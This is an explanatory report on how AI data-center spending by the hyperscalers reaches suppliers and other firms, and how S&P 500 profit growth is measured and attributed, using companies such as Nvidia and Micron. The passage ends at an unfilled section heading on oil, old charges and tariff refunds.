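# Do the economic gains from AI spending reach firms beyond those that build AI, and how can that be measured?

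## AI spending and the ways its gains can reach other firms

AI runs in data centers, which are large buildings full of servers, and a handful of American companies pay for most of the new ones. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta spend the most, with Oracle well behind. All five are hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centers. Their capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on servers, buildings and other assets that last for years, has grown so fast since 2023 that economists now look for its effects in statistics for the whole US economy.

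Some AI spending goes to many other companies, such as chipmakers and construction firms. It is much less clear whether companies such as banks and grocery chains benefit. The answer also depends on the measure used, because profits can rise without job growth, and share prices can move years before profits or jobs do.

### How much the companies spend

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent $416 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, 66% more than in 2024, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), by the same author, reports that the four companies spent more than $210 billion from July to September 2026. They planned to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the full year.

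| Company | Capex in 2025 | Plan for 2026, as of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $134.7 billion | $220 billion |
| Microsoft | $118 billion | $170 billion |
| Alphabet | $91.5 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $72.2 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $416 billion | $720–740 billion |

US businesses together were investing $4.3 trillion a year in factories, office buildings, machines and software in early 2026, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). The four companies' plans equal about a sixth of that, though part of their money goes into data centers abroad.

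*Financing the AI Buildout*, by the Columbia University economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), provides a longer series that adds Oracle to the four companies. Capex at the five was about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh expects it to pass $800 billion in 2026 and, for the first time, to exceed the cash from their operations. The paper also breaks down the cost of a typical AI campus drawing 200 megawatts, roughly the electricity use of 170,000 American households. Computing equipment accounts for $5.6 billion of the $8.2 billion total, the building for $2.2 billion and power infrastructure for $0.4 billion. About two-thirds of the money therefore goes to businesses that make and assemble computing hardware, and the rest goes to builders and electrical firms.

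Forecasts of large technology companies' capital spending in 2027 range from about $1 trillion to more than $1.5 trillion, and much of the difference comes from how many companies each forecaster includes. In early November 2026, the analysts' consensus for the four largest spenders was $1.04 trillion, according to a note from the investment bank Jefferies cited in 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026). Goldman Sachs expected $1.2 trillion from the five largest US hyperscalers, above the consensus of $1.1 trillion, according to الاقتصادية's *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026). The research firm TrendForce adds four Chinese companies (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu) to the five American ones and forecasts more than $1.5 trillion, up from $957 billion in 2026. Some of that increase comes from higher component prices rather than larger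 purchases, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026).

Analysts have underestimated the growth of hyperscaler capex three years running, according to Goldman figures that 李 reports in *美股三季报下周拉开帷幕*. At the start of 2024 they expected it to grow 19%, and it grew 54%. For 2025 they expected 22%, and it grew 73%. For 2026 they expected 36%, and by October it was growing at about 96%. Amazon and Alphabet have both told investors to expect more spending in 2027. But by Fitzgerald's count, the four companies' free cash flow, the cash left over after capex, fell 70% in a year to $62 billion, so any forecast for 2027 is partly a guess about how willing lenders will be to fund the spending. Christopher Wood of Jefferies thinks the spending race could peak in 2026, or at least pause.

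### What reported capex includes and leaves out

Reported capex covers everything a company buys or builds for the long term, whether or not it relates to AI. Amazon is the clearest case, since it also runs a retail business with warehouses and trucks. Its capex was $134.7 billion in 2025, of which $96.5 billion went to Amazon Web Services, its cloud division. Platformonomics lists treating the other $38 billion as data center spending among the most common errors in the field. Alphabet's capex is harder to separate, because its data centers serve search and YouTube as well as its AI models and cloud customers. The Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, accept that the trend in hyperscaler capex reflects the AI boom, but they find the level hard to interpret because it combines AI and other spending.

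Some tallies err in the other direction and understate spending because they omit finance leases, which let a company acquire equipment on terms close to buying it with borrowed money. At Microsoft, these leases came to $29 billion in 2025, about a quarter of its spending. The 2025 total that Axios took from Bloomberg for the same four companies was $359 billion instead of $416 billion, probably in part because the two totals treat such leases differently.

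With an ordinary lease, another company builds and owns the data center and the hyperscaler pays rent, so the construction spending appears in the landlord's accounts. Meta's Hyperion project in Louisiana works roughly this way. Meta owns 20% of a separate company that holds the $27 billion project, and has committed to pay for the use of the buildings. Sean (2026), in *Leases Not Yet Commenced*, counts about $1.3 trillion of leases that Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle have signed but that have not started. US accounting rules keep a lease off the balance sheet until the landlord hands over the building, so companies disclose these commitments in footnotes. The $1.3 trillion is a simple sum of payments over many years, so it can't be meaningfully added to a single year's capex.

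In August 2026, the Wall Street Journal counted a still larger total, $1.2 trillion of leases that had not yet started and $1.9 trillion of purchase commitments at nine technology companies, according to 董's *AI暗雷！美科技巨头表外负债膨胀至3万亿美元，约为年资本开支的5倍*. The companies had spent about $600 billion on capex in the past year. The nine include both Nvidia and its customers, so the total may count the same chip twice, once in a hyperscaler's order and once in Nvidia's order to its manufacturers.

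A server maker earns the same from a rack whether Meta or a company it leases from buys it. As leasing grows, hyperscaler capex therefore becomes a worse guide to suppliers' revenue.

### Builders, suppliers and users

This report sorts firms into three groups. AI builders are the hyperscalers and the companies that develop AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. AI suppliers are the companies that builders and landlords pay to equip, construct or power data centers, from chipmakers to electrical contractors. AI users, such as an insurer that handles claims with a chatbot, use AI in their own business but neither build it nor supply the data center buildout.

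Most of the figures in this debate come from the stock market, where investors group companies differently. A company's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. A share index combines the share prices of a chosen list of companies into one number. The best-known US index is the S&P 500, which covers about 500 large companies. Companies with a higher market value count for more in the index, and the ten largest make up about 40% of its value. Investors often split the index into the Magnificent Seven (Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Tesla) and the other 493.

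Measures of whether AI gains have spread depend heavily on how firms are grouped, as Nvidia and Micron show. Nvidia designs the processors that do most AI computing. Micron makes the memory chips that work alongside them and has recently depended on the same orders. Before the results for the third quarter of 2026 came out, Goldman expected S&P 500 earnings per share to rise 27% year over year, with Micron supplying 19% of that increase and Nvidia 15%, according to 李. Nvidia belongs to the Magnificent Seven and Micron to the other 493 companies. Comparing the two groups therefore makes Micron's gains look like evidence that profit growth has spread beyond the Seven, although they come from the same spending as Nvidia's.

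The gains look much more widespread when only the AI builders are excluded than when their suppliers are excluded too. Goldman attributed 19% of the expected profit growth to the hyperscalers, which leaves 81% for all other companies, including Nvidia and Micron. But other AI infrastructure companies accounted for 54%, leaving only 27% for companies outside the sector. Some of that 27% came from oil companies that gained when trouble in the Strait of Hormuz raised the price of crude. Even a far larger share would not prove that companies gained from *using* AI. Analysts still expected profits to grow by 10% at companies other than the ten that contributed most, according to 정 (2026), in *美 S&P500 기업 3분기 순이익 전년보다 30% 증가 전망*.

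Firms that use AI are the hardest group to find in the data. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade what each company wrote about AI in its annual filing, from no adoption to deep integration. In 2025, 11% of the companies had built AI deeply into their business and another 10% used it in production. Two-thirds of these adopters were technology firms, many of which build AI or sell to firms that do. Only about 35 adopters, or 7% of the index, were outside the technology sector. The method probably misses firms whose staff use chatbots but whose filings don't mention it. Still, it suggests that few large companies could yet show a gain from serious use.

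### Three routes to other firms

The firms that gain soonest from AI spending are those that supply the buildout. A contractor who wires a data center has revenue within months, and keeps it even if the data center never earns its owner anything. Suppliers' profits are therefore good evidence that builders are spending, but not that AI is useful. These profits also depend on new orders, so if capital spending levels off, suppliers stop growing even though the servers they have sold keep running.

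The gains from using AI arrive more slowly than those from building it, but they could outlast the construction. A firm that buys an AI tool hopes to do the same work at lower cost or to sell something new. Soto and colleagues describe the usual order with such a technology: it gets better and cheaper, firms invest in it and adopt it, and measurable productivity gains come last. Adopters may look less productive at first because they spend on reorganization, data systems and integration before they see a return. The New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics (2026) warns that this can raise production costs for a time. Economists call the dip and later rise a productivity J-curve. Yu and colleagues found something like it in profits, with higher margins among firms that had integrated AI deeply, but they found no link between adoption and revenue per employee. They make no causal claim,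 and profitable firms may simply have more to spend on AI.

The buildout also changes prices for companies that have nothing to do with AI. It does so through three markets:

- **Capital.** The Bank for International Settlements' bulletin *Financing the AI boom* (2026) describes a shift from paying for AI investment out of cash flow to paying for it with debt. A furniture maker that wants a loan now competes with Meta for lenders' money. Jefferies saw a marked widening in the extra interest that corporate borrowers pay, which it read as worry about AI financing.
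- **Inputs.** Land under a new data center might otherwise have held a warehouse, as Axios notes. Memory chips are another case. Micron's quarterly revenue went from $11.2 billion to $54.2 billion in a year, and its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, from 46% to 87%. A margin does not jump like that on volume alone. Higher prices must explain much of it, and anyone who buys memory for cars or phones faces those prices too.
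- **Labor.** An electrician whom two data center projects want to hire can ask for more. That is a gain for the electrician and a cost for the hospital that needs rewiring.

Most of these effects are losses for the buyer and gains for the seller, so they redistribute income as much as they create it. AI spending can also affect one firm in several ways. In the same year, a power company may sell electricity to a data center, use AI to forecast demand and pay more for its transformers.

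### Which gains to count

Profit is what a firm's owners have left after costs, and wages are what its workers earn. Output, which gross domestic product measures for a country, is the value of what people and firms produce there. Share values reflect what investors will pay today for a claim on future profits. Consumer surplus is the most customers would have paid for something, minus what they did pay. These measures can't be added together, because wages and profits come out of output, and share values are based on expected future profits.

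AI can easily lower a firm's costs without raising its profit. Suppose an insurer charges $110 for a policy that costs $100 to handle, and AI cuts the cost to $90. If no rival has the tool, the insurer can keep its price the same and raise its profit from $10 to $20. If every rival has it, competition may push the price down to $100. Customers then save $10, but the insurer's profit is still $10, so the benefit of AI would not show up in company profits. In both cases, the workers who used to handle the policies may be worse off.

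Output and profit can also diverge. When a US data center buys imported servers, the purchase adds to GDP as investment but is subtracted as imports. An American company that designed the chips may still earn a great deal on them. The spending may not create many jobs either, because data centers need a lot of capital and few workers.

Unlike the other gains, share values can change before profits do, or move in the opposite direction from the business news. In late October 2026, Alphabet announced that its cloud revenue had more than doubled, but its overall results fell short of expectations. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reported that its shares fell almost 13%, reducing its market value by $500 billion. Soto and colleagues see the same mismatch on a larger scale. Markets have reacted strongly to each new development in AI, while data on total output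 and employment showed few signs of a broad change by mid-2026.

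## How one company's capital spending becomes another company's profit

A hyperscaler's payments for a data center pass through several layers of companies. The Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga estimate in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) that a modern rack of servers with 72 AI processors costs about $4.5 million to deploy. About two-thirds of that, or $3 million, pays for the rack itself, and the rest pays for land, the building, electrical systems, liquid cooling and other infrastructure. This split is close to the one at Van Nieuwerburgh's typical campus.

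### Who gets paid

A server maker such as Dell or Supermicro assembles the rack from thousands of parts, including networking modules and cooling equipment. The processors are the most expensive parts. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design most of these and pay other companies, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. TSMC buys its machines from companies such as ASML and Applied Materials. Micron and its Asian competitors supply the memory. Schneider Electric and similar companies provide equipment for the rest of the data center, and contractors put up the building.

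Power companies earn most of their money from a server rack after it is deployed. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack costs about $0.2 million a year to run, including electricity, maintenance and networking. That is less than 5% of the cost of deploying it, but the owner pays it every year the servers run.

Carpinelli and colleagues describe the main hardware markets as oligopolies, in which a few firms earn high margins and new competitors struggle to enter. Nvidia's latest results show how high those margins can be, as do the Micron results that 박 (2026) reports in *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'*.

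| | Nvidia, quarter to October 2026 | Nvidia, a year earlier | Micron, June–August 2026 | Micron, a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $115.8 billion | $57.0 billion | $54.2 billion | $11.3 billion |
| Gross margin | 75% | 73% | 87% | 46% |
| Operating income | $77.5 billion | $36.0 billion | $43.8 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Operating margin | 67% | 63% | 81% | 32% |
| Net income | $65.3 billion | $31.9 billion | $37.7 billion | $3.2 billion |

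Of every $100 in revenue, Nvidia spent about $25 on making its products and $8 on research, sales and administration, leaving $67 in operating profit. Data centers brought in 93% of its revenue. Its profits also lead to orders for its suppliers. By October its supply commitments had reached $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

The two companies' profits grew for different reasons. Nvidia's revenue and production costs both roughly doubled, so it sold far more hardware at about the same markup. Micron's revenue rose by $43 billion, while its production costs rose by only about $1 billion, judging by its margins. Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) attributes the higher margin to rising memory prices. Prices also rose for memory used outside data centers. Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* reports that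 the client business was Micron's only unit to ship less memory that quarter. Micron's mobile, client, automotive and embedded units together brought in $19.9 billion, more than a third of its revenue, so a good part of its extra profit came from makers of phones, computers and cars.

### Why the seller's profit comes before the buyer's cost

When a supplier delivers a server, it records the whole price as revenue and subtracts what the server cost to make. Because the server will last for years, the buyer records it as an asset rather than an immediate expense and spreads the cost over its expected useful life as depreciation, a yearly charge against profit. For a while, the purchase therefore adds more to the seller's profit than it takes from the buyer's.

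Suppose a hyperscaler buys $60 billion of servers at the start of a year and expects them to last six years. The supplier spends $24 billion to make them and earns a profit of $36 billion. The hyperscaler charges $10 billion of depreciation a year. Before the servers earn any revenue, and ignoring taxes, the two companies' profits change as follows:

| | Year 1 | Each of years 2–6 | Six-year total |
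|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's profit | +$36 billion | 0 | +$36 billion |
| Buyer's depreciation | −$10 billion | −$10 billion | −$60 billion |
| Combined profit | +$26 billion | −$10 billion | −$24 billion |

The six-year total is negative because the $24 billion left both companies as payments to workers and the supplier's own suppliers. Part of that money is profit for those suppliers. If $5 billion of it goes to a memory maker with an operating margin of 80%, the three companies' combined first-year profit is $30 billion.

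The early gain disappears if spending stops growing. If the hyperscaler buys another $60 billion of servers every year, the supplier keeps earning $36 billion, but the hyperscaler's depreciation builds up. Combined profit is up $26 billion in the first year, $16 billion in the second and $6 billion in the third. It is down $4 billion in the fourth year, and $24 billion a year from the sixth year on. Without any revenue from the servers, spending would have to grow by about 27% a year to keep the change in combined profit above zero. Hyperscaler capex has been growing much faster than that, which inflates the sector's combined profits. According to 李, analysts in October 2026 expected growth to slow to 37% in 2027, though Goldman thought it would exceed 50%.

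### What the servers have to earn

To recover its $60 billion, the hyperscaler needs to earn $10 billion a year from the servers beyond their running costs. Carpinelli and colleagues' figures imply that running that much equipment costs about $4 billion a year, so the servers must bring in about $14 billion a year. If the hyperscaler also wants a 10% annual return on its money, they must bring in about $18 billion a year. Buildings and cooling would raise the required revenue further.

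The servers need to earn only $24 billion after running costs over six years to restore the two companies' combined profit, because the supplier kept $36 billion of the purchase price as profit. Combined profits can therefore look healthy while the hyperscaler is losing money on its servers.

Carpinelli and colleagues think new data centers earn their money back quickly. They found large cloud providers quoting between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year to rent a rack that costs $4.5 million to deploy, so a fully used rack would pay for itself in about a year. At the lower price, the servers in the example would bring in more than $130 billion a year, about nine times what they need to earn. Returns that high seem unlikely to be typical, because large customers negotiate their own prices, which are often secret, and a cloud provider also has to pay for software and security. Still, demand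 is strong. According to 李, cloud revenue at the hyperscalers rose 48% in the second quarter of 2026, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft together had almost $1.7 trillion of cloud contracts still to fulfill. The hyperscalers do not separate AI from ordinary cloud services in these figures.

The effect on AI builders' combined profit also depends on who rents the servers. If OpenAI rents them with money from its investors, the hyperscaler's revenue is OpenAI's expense, so the rent adds nothing to the combined profit. That profit rises when a household pays for a chatbot or an insurer pays for an AI tool. The insurer then has a new cost, which it must recover through savings or extra sales.

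### From two companies to the whole economy

The example leaves out what happens to the $24 billion after it reaches workers and smaller suppliers. The Kalecki-Levy identity takes account of this. It is an equation for the total profits of an economy, which the Polish economist Michał Kalecki and the American businessman Jerome Levy worked out separately in the early twentieth century. Its starting point is that a country's investment must equal its saving plus what it borrows from abroad. Companies save whatever profit they do not pay out as dividends, households save part of their income, and a government saves when it runs a surplus. Rearranging the equation to isolate profits gives:

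after-tax profits = net investment + dividends − household saving + government deficit + current account balance

Net investment is spending on new assets minus depreciation on existing ones. The current account balance is mostly exports minus imports, plus net income from abroad.

In the first year of the example, net investment rises by $50 billion, which is the $60 billion purchase minus $10 billion of depreciation. If the other terms stay the same, profits across the economy also rise by $50 billion. The hyperscaler and its supplier account for $26 billion, and the rest goes to shops, landlords and other businesses as the people who received the $24 billion spend it. If they save it all instead, household saving rises by $24 billion and total profits rise by only $26 billion. Domestic profits also rise by only $26 billion if the supplier pays the $24 billion to a factory abroad, as American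 chip designers often do, because imports then lower the current account balance by that amount. In each of the next five years, depreciation on the servers reduces net investment, and therefore profits, by $10 billion.

The equation always holds for an economy as a whole because it follows from accounting definitions, but it does not prove that investment causes profits. Crediting the servers with the full $50 billion assumes that they did not replace other investment and that saving, dividends, the government deficit and the current account did not change in response. If Meta's borrowing raises interest rates and a developer therefore cancels $60 billion of apartment buildings, total investment stays the same, and the identity gives no reason to expect higher profits overall. Chip designers may still gain, but at the expense of companies that would have worked on the apartments.

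The identity also cannot show whether the servers were worth buying. During construction, a useless data center adds as much to profits as a useful one that costs the same, as long as the owner has not yet written down the useless one.

### How long the chips last

The six-year life in the example is an estimate, and the buyer's reported profit depends on it. If the hyperscaler expected the servers to last three years, depreciation would be $20 billion a year and the combined first-year gain would fall from $26 billion to $16 billion. Cash flows and the $60 billion in total depreciation would not change. A company that assumes too long a life reports higher profits at first, then has to record the remaining cost when it retires the equipment early.

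AI chips may wear out or lose their value early. Carpinelli and colleagues note that better chips keep arriving, which makes the old ones less attractive to run, and that intense heat may make chips fail more often. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry argued that the hyperscalers were understating depreciation by overestimating the chips' useful lives. Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that its customers' estimates of four to six years reflected how long the chips stay in use, and that processors it had released in 2020 were still in heavy use. At the start of 2025 Amazon cut the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta extended the expected life of some of its own to five and a half.

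Carpinelli and colleagues think some of the worries may be exaggerated, because owners can move older chips to other work and recover their costs quickly. A rack that pays for itself in about a year is a good investment even if it lasts only three years. But this argument depends on rental prices staying high. A glut of computing power would lower the rent on both old and new chips, and probably push the oldest out of use first. Nvidia's evidence that old chips are busy comes from a period when computing power was scarce, so it doesn't show how long they would stay in use during a glut.

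### When a supplier backs its customers

Nvidia has helped some of its customers raise money. By October 2026 it had agreed to guarantee up to $118 billion of its partners' obligations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). Under a guarantee, Nvidia pays if its partner can't. As much as $105 billion of that is for a data center campus in Ohio, which OpenAI will rent.

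In *The Guarantor of Last Resort*, Sridharan and Raghavendra M. use Nvidia's August disclosures to show its many roles in a campus leased to OpenAI. The campus will draw 4.25 gigawatts, and the leases run for 20 years. Nvidia guarantees the project, is investing $1.5 billion in its developer and will be the only supplier of its computing hardware. Each generation of equipment at the site could bring Nvidia between $150 billion and $200 billion in revenue. Nvidia also helps some smaller cloud companies borrow by promising to pay for a minimum share of their capacity. In return, it takes part of their revenue above the minimum.

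These arrangements let the seller report profits sooner but leave it with some of the risk. If the supplier in the example had guaranteed a $60 billion loan to its customer, it could still report its $36 billion profit on delivery. If the customer later failed, the supplier might have to repay lenders more than the profit it had reported. Kathryn Harrigan of Columbia Business School says in *With Jensen Huang back as CEO, Nvidia's SEC probe puts CFO Colette* (Estrada, 2026) that such support makes it harder to tell how many chips customers would buy without it.

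Nvidia's sales figures give a rough upper limit on how much of its data center revenue comes from customers that need its help to raise money. In the quarter to October 2026, hyperscale customers bought $60.1 billion of its data center products, about 70% more than a year earlier. AI cloud companies, industrial firms and other businesses bought $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as the year before. More than half of the revenue therefore came from large companies that can mostly raise money on their own credit. Most customers that need Nvidia's help are probably in the other, faster-growing group, which also includes many that don't need it.

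Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, answered some of the criticism in November. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026), she said the OpenAI guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way, and promised that Nvidia would be "disciplined and selective" in its support. The guarantees take effect gradually as construction proceeds, and Nvidia had paid nothing under them by October 25. These conditions make Nvidia less likely to back a project that never gets started, but they offer less protection if the campus opens and OpenAI later can't pay the rent.

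Kress had reportedly raised concerns within Nvidia in the spring about how it chose borrowers and valued its guarantees. The US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), is now looking into Nvidia's accounting. The inquiry is at an early stage, its precise focus is unknown, and it could end without charges, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*. Nvidia did not respond to Estrada's request for comment.

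### Gains on stakes in AI companies

Some of the profit that companies report during the AI boom comes from increases in the value of shares they own, rather than from sales. Alphabet and Amazon, for example, own stakes in Anthropic, which is privately held. When a private company sells new shares at a higher price, its existing shareholders can often record the increase in the value of their stakes as profit, even if they have sold none of their shares. A 10% stake in a company whose value rises from $300 billion to $900 billion would produce a $60 billion gain without bringing in any cash.

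Goldman Sachs estimated that large technology companies made about $150 billion from such revaluations in the second quarter of 2026, equal to 12% of S&P 500 earnings per share, according to 李. Most of it went to Alphabet and Amazon. Alphabet recorded $77.1 billion of unrealized gains on its investments, and Amazon recorded $53.4 billion of non-operating investment income, according to 凤凰网's *两大巨头靠炒股赚千亿，标普500财报风险藏不住了* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. S&P 500 profits grew 52% over the year with the two companies' gains and 33% without them. Those growth rates imply that the gains made up about an eighth of the index's profits in the quarter, in line with Goldman's estimate.

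Both companies disclosed the gains. Alphabet described its gains as unrealized, and Amazon reported its gains outside operating income. Headlines about total profit growth are more likely to mislead readers than the companies' own reports, because they mix these gains with the money companies earn from customers. The gains also fall outside the Kalecki-Levy identity, because national accounts exclude changes in the value of existing assets from profits. Total reported profits can therefore grow much faster than investment would explain.

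The gains are still partly connected to AI spending. A higher valuation lets Anthropic raise more money, much of which it spends renting computing power, partly from Amazon and Google. Investor enthusiasm can therefore increase both a cloud company's revenue and the value of its stake. Both could also fall together, and Savita Subramanian of Bank of America warned clients that gains of this kind can turn into losses just as quickly. Goldman did not expect gains on the same scale in the third quarter. Laidley (2026) reports in *Third-Quarter Earnings Are Going Well—Unless You're Big Tech* that the value of Alphabet's share portfolio fell by nearly $9 billion that quarter, reducing its profit.

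## How widely profit growth is shared among large listed companies

S&P 500 companies earned roughly a third more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. For the first time since 2022, the combined profits of the other 493 companies grew faster than those of the Magnificent Seven, which Laidley described as momentum shifting to the broader market. But both groups include companies that build and supply data centers, and one of those in the 493, Micron, accounts for most or all of the difference in growth between the groups.

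### Growth rates and contributions

A company's growth rate compares its profit with what it earned a year earlier. Its contribution to the index's growth compares the change in its profit with what all the companies together earned a year earlier:

contribution = (company's profit now − company's profit a year earlier) ÷ index's total profit a year earlier

A company's contribution to the index's profit growth, in percentage points, is its own profit growth rate multiplied by its share of the index's profit a year earlier. The contributions of all the companies add up to the index's growth rate.

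Nordqvist (2026), in *Why strong headline earnings growth needs a closer look*, imagines two businesses that earned $100 and $10 last year. The larger one's profit rises 20% to $120 and the smaller one's falls by half to $5, so their combined profit grows 13.6%, from $110 to $125. The larger business contributes just over 18 percentage points to that growth, while the smaller one subtracts only about 4.5. The larger business therefore supplies 133% of the growth. A company's share can exceed 100% when other companies' profits fall.

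Micron's profit for the second quarter of 2026 grew more than 1,200% from a year earlier and contributed 4.66 percentage points of the S&P 500's estimated 24.4% profit growth, according to *S&P 500 Earnings Insight* (Dhillon, 2026), which uses figures from the data company LSEG. Micron had therefore earned less than 0.4% of the index's profit a year earlier, and it could contribute this much only because its profit had multiplied.

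LSEG estimated that Micron contributed 5.79 percentage points of the S&P 500's 30.7% earnings growth for the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Micron and Nvidia Lead Nearly 35% of S&P 500 Earnings Growth Forecast* (2026). Micron's profit rose by $34.5 billion that quarter, so each point of index growth was worth about $6 billion, and the companies in the index had together earned about $600 billion a year earlier. These approximate figures help in judging the size of other companies' gains.

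Analysts often recalculate the index's profit growth without its largest contributors. In October, the financial data company FactSet estimated growth of 29%, or 20% without Micron and Nvidia. The two companies had earned about 6% of the year-earlier profits. The other companies had earned 94%, and their 20% growth contributed just under 19 percentage points. That leaves about 10 points for Micron and Nvidia, or 35% of the growth. LSEG's figures give nearly the same share. The contribution is larger than the 9-point gap between the two growth rates because the 20% rate also leaves the two companies' profits out of the year-earlier total.

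### How forecasts turn into results

Companies report their results over many weeks. In the meantime, data firms publish a blended growth rate, which combines the actual profits of companies that have reported with analysts' forecasts for the rest. In an example from FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2025), a company earned $1.00 a share a year ago and analysts expect it to earn $1.05, so it enters the calculation with growth of 5%. If it then reports $1.10, its growth becomes 10% and the index's rate rises slightly.

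Blended rates published early in the season are mostly forecasts. According to Nordqvist, 9% of S&P 500 companies had reported by October 16, and 60% had by October 30. The rate usually rises as results arrive, because analysts usually cut their forecasts during a quarter and companies then beat the lower numbers. Those cuts have averaged 2.2% over the past five years. According to FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026), analysts instead raised their third-quarter forecasts by 1.3% in the summer of 2026, which made them harder to beat. By early November companies were reporting profits 2.7% above forecasts, compared with a five-year average of 7.5%, according to MarketWatch's *Corporate America's profit numbers are just barely beating Wall Street's expectations* (2026).

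A blended rate can also be far from the final figure. In July 2026, FactSet's *Are "Magnificent 7" Companies Still Top Contributors to S&P 500 Earnings Growth* (Butters, 2026) put second-quarter earnings growth at 24.7%, with Micron and Nvidia as the largest contributors. Actual growth was about 52%. Revaluation gains on stakes in private companies had unexpectedly made Alphabet and Amazon the largest contributors, according to MarketWatch's *These surprising stocks could be some of the biggest drivers* (2026).

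### The Magnificent Seven and the other 493

FactSet's estimates for the third quarter reversed between October and November. The last figures in the table come from *从Mag7到Lag7！四年来首次，科技七巨头盈利增速不及标普493* (樊, 2026) and include Nvidia's results of November 17. On December 1, the growth rate for the other 493 companies still combined reported results with estimates, because a few companies had yet to report.

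| Date of FactSet's figures | Magnificent Seven | Other 493 |
|---|---|---|
| July 20 | 31.8% | 25.5% |
| September 30 | 33.6% | 27.7% |
| October 19 | 33.2% | 27.7% |
| Early November | 29% | 33.6% |
| December 1 | 27.0% | 34.7% |

The Seven's profits were 4.9% below forecasts, while profits for the index as a whole were 3.5% above forecasts. Nvidia did not cause the shortfall, since its net income was $65.3 billion and in October analysts had expected a little under $60 billion.

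Two one-off losses contributed heavily to the gap. Alphabet lost nearly $9 billion on its share portfolio, and Laidley reports that Meta took a $10 billion legal charge. FactSet's October figures imply that the Seven had earned about 24% of the index's profit a year earlier, or roughly $140 billion. The two losses therefore reduced the Seven's growth by as much as 13 points before tax. After tax, the reduction was probably still larger than the final gap of 7.7 points. But Meta also took large charges in the third quarter of 2025, which made the Seven's growth look faster this time. Either group could show faster profit growth, depending on which charges an analyst excludes.

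Profit growth varies widely among the Seven. In October, FactSet expected their combined profit to grow 33.2%, but only 7.5% without Nvidia and Meta, according to Nordqvist. Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Tesla together were thus expected to grow more slowly than many companies outside the Seven. Earlier in the year, Butters calculated from forecasts for the whole of 2026 that profit would grow 13.2% at the six companies other than Nvidia and 15.9% at the 493 companies outside the Seven. In July, Citi argued that investors should stop treating the Seven as one group, according to 樊, and divided them into companies that supply computing power and companies that pay for the capital spending.

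The group whose profit grows faster also does not necessarily contribute more to the index's growth. In October, FactSet expected the Seven to grow faster, but the other 493 companies were still contributing almost three-quarters of the growth because they had started with about three-quarters of the profit. BNY's *Are earnings broadening beyond the magnificent 7?* describes it as encouraging that the rest of the market was likely to contribute more to growth in 2026 than the Seven. Given their larger starting share, the rest would contribute more unless their profit grew less than about a third as fast as the Seven's.

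### Where to count Micron

The other 493 companies include AI suppliers such as Micron and Broadcom, as well as grocery chains and insurers. In Butters' July estimates, four of the five largest contributors to second-quarter profit growth were among these 493: Micron and Broadcom, which supply AI data centers, and Exxon Mobil and Chevron, which produce oil.

Micron alone added about 7.6 points to the growth of the other 493 in the third quarter. Its effect on the comparison can be estimated from FactSet's December growth rates and the approximate dollar totals above:

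| Treatment of Micron | Magnificent Seven | Remaining companies |
|---|---|---|
| In the other 493 | 27.0% | 34.7% |
| Left out | 27.0% | about 27% |
| Counted with the Seven | about 50% | about 27% |

Without Micron, the other companies' lead over the Magnificent Seven in profit growth almost disappears. If Micron is counted with the Seven, alongside Nvidia, that group's profits grow almost twice as fast as those of the rest. Bank of America, which coined the name Magnificent Seven, now also follows an "AI Big 10" that adds Micron, Broadcom and AMD to the seven, according to 樊. That group includes more of the suppliers, but it also keeps Apple and Tesla, which are neither large data center suppliers nor hyperscalers.

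Official industry sectors don't separate the companies that build AI from those that use it. Micron and Nvidia both belong to information technology, but so do software companies that mainly use AI or sell it to others. Makers of transformers and cooling equipment generally count as industrial companies, even when data centers are their largest customers. Goldman Sachs groups companies by theme instead. The preview that 李 describes credited 54% of profit growth to AI infrastructure and 19% to the hyperscalers.

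The gains were concentrated even among the suppliers. Micron and Nvidia accounted for 34 of the 54 percentage points in Goldman's AI infrastructure group, and Broadcom presumably accounted for another 5. All other AI infrastructure companies together contributed about 15% of the index's growth.

Grouping whole companies by theme has its own weakness, because many suppliers also serve other customers. Micron also sells memory for phones and cars, so counting all of its profit as an AI gain overstates how much money comes directly from data centers. That count is less misleading about why profit grew, since AI demand helped to raise memory prices for everyone. An electrical equipment maker with a fifth of its sales going to data centers is harder to classify, because either including or excluding the whole company would be wrong.

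### Oil, old charges and tariff refunds

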